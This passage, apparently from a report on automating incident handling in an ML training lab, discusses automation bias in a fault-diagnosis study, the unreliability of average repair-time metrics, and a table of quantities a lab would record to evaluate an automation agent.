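Two hours is too short for much skill to fade, yet when the aid misdiagnosed one fault near the end of that period, 18 of the 42 students accepted its diagnosis. Eleven of those 18 had checked all the readings needed to tell that the aid was wrong. Of the 14 students who had no aid, 13 identified the fault correctly. Like the nurses' mistakes, these had nothing to do with lost skill, but similar mistakes in a cluster would still waste training time.

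### What a lab would have to record

Comparing average repair times before and after adopting the agent would not be enough. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulations to show that such averages are a poor basis for decisions. According to Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for*, a change that always shortened incidents still appeared to lengthen them in 38%, 40% and 20% of the simulations for three companies. Those companies' data contained 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, according to USENIX conference slides. A lab with six hard incidents a year has far less data, so it would have to estimate D from prepared faults like those in the monthly exercise.

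| Quantity | What to record |
|---|---|
| R | Incidents that automation resolved, leaving out those that soon came back |
| S | Training time lost in similar incidents with and without automation |
| H | Incidents that people resolved, including those that automation had tried first |
| D | How long engineers take over comparable prepared faults each year, with the agent and without it, and how often real runs have to wait for a diagnosis |
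| Wasted time | How long automation worked on each incident before a person took over |
| Silent errors | When each one began, when somebody noticed it and how much training the lab discarded |
| Worst incident | The longest stop each year and what caused it |

S becomes hard to measure once automation handles every routine incident, because nobody knows how long a person would have taken. A lab could keep its estimate of S up to date by letting people handle a few randomly chosen incidents on small jobs.
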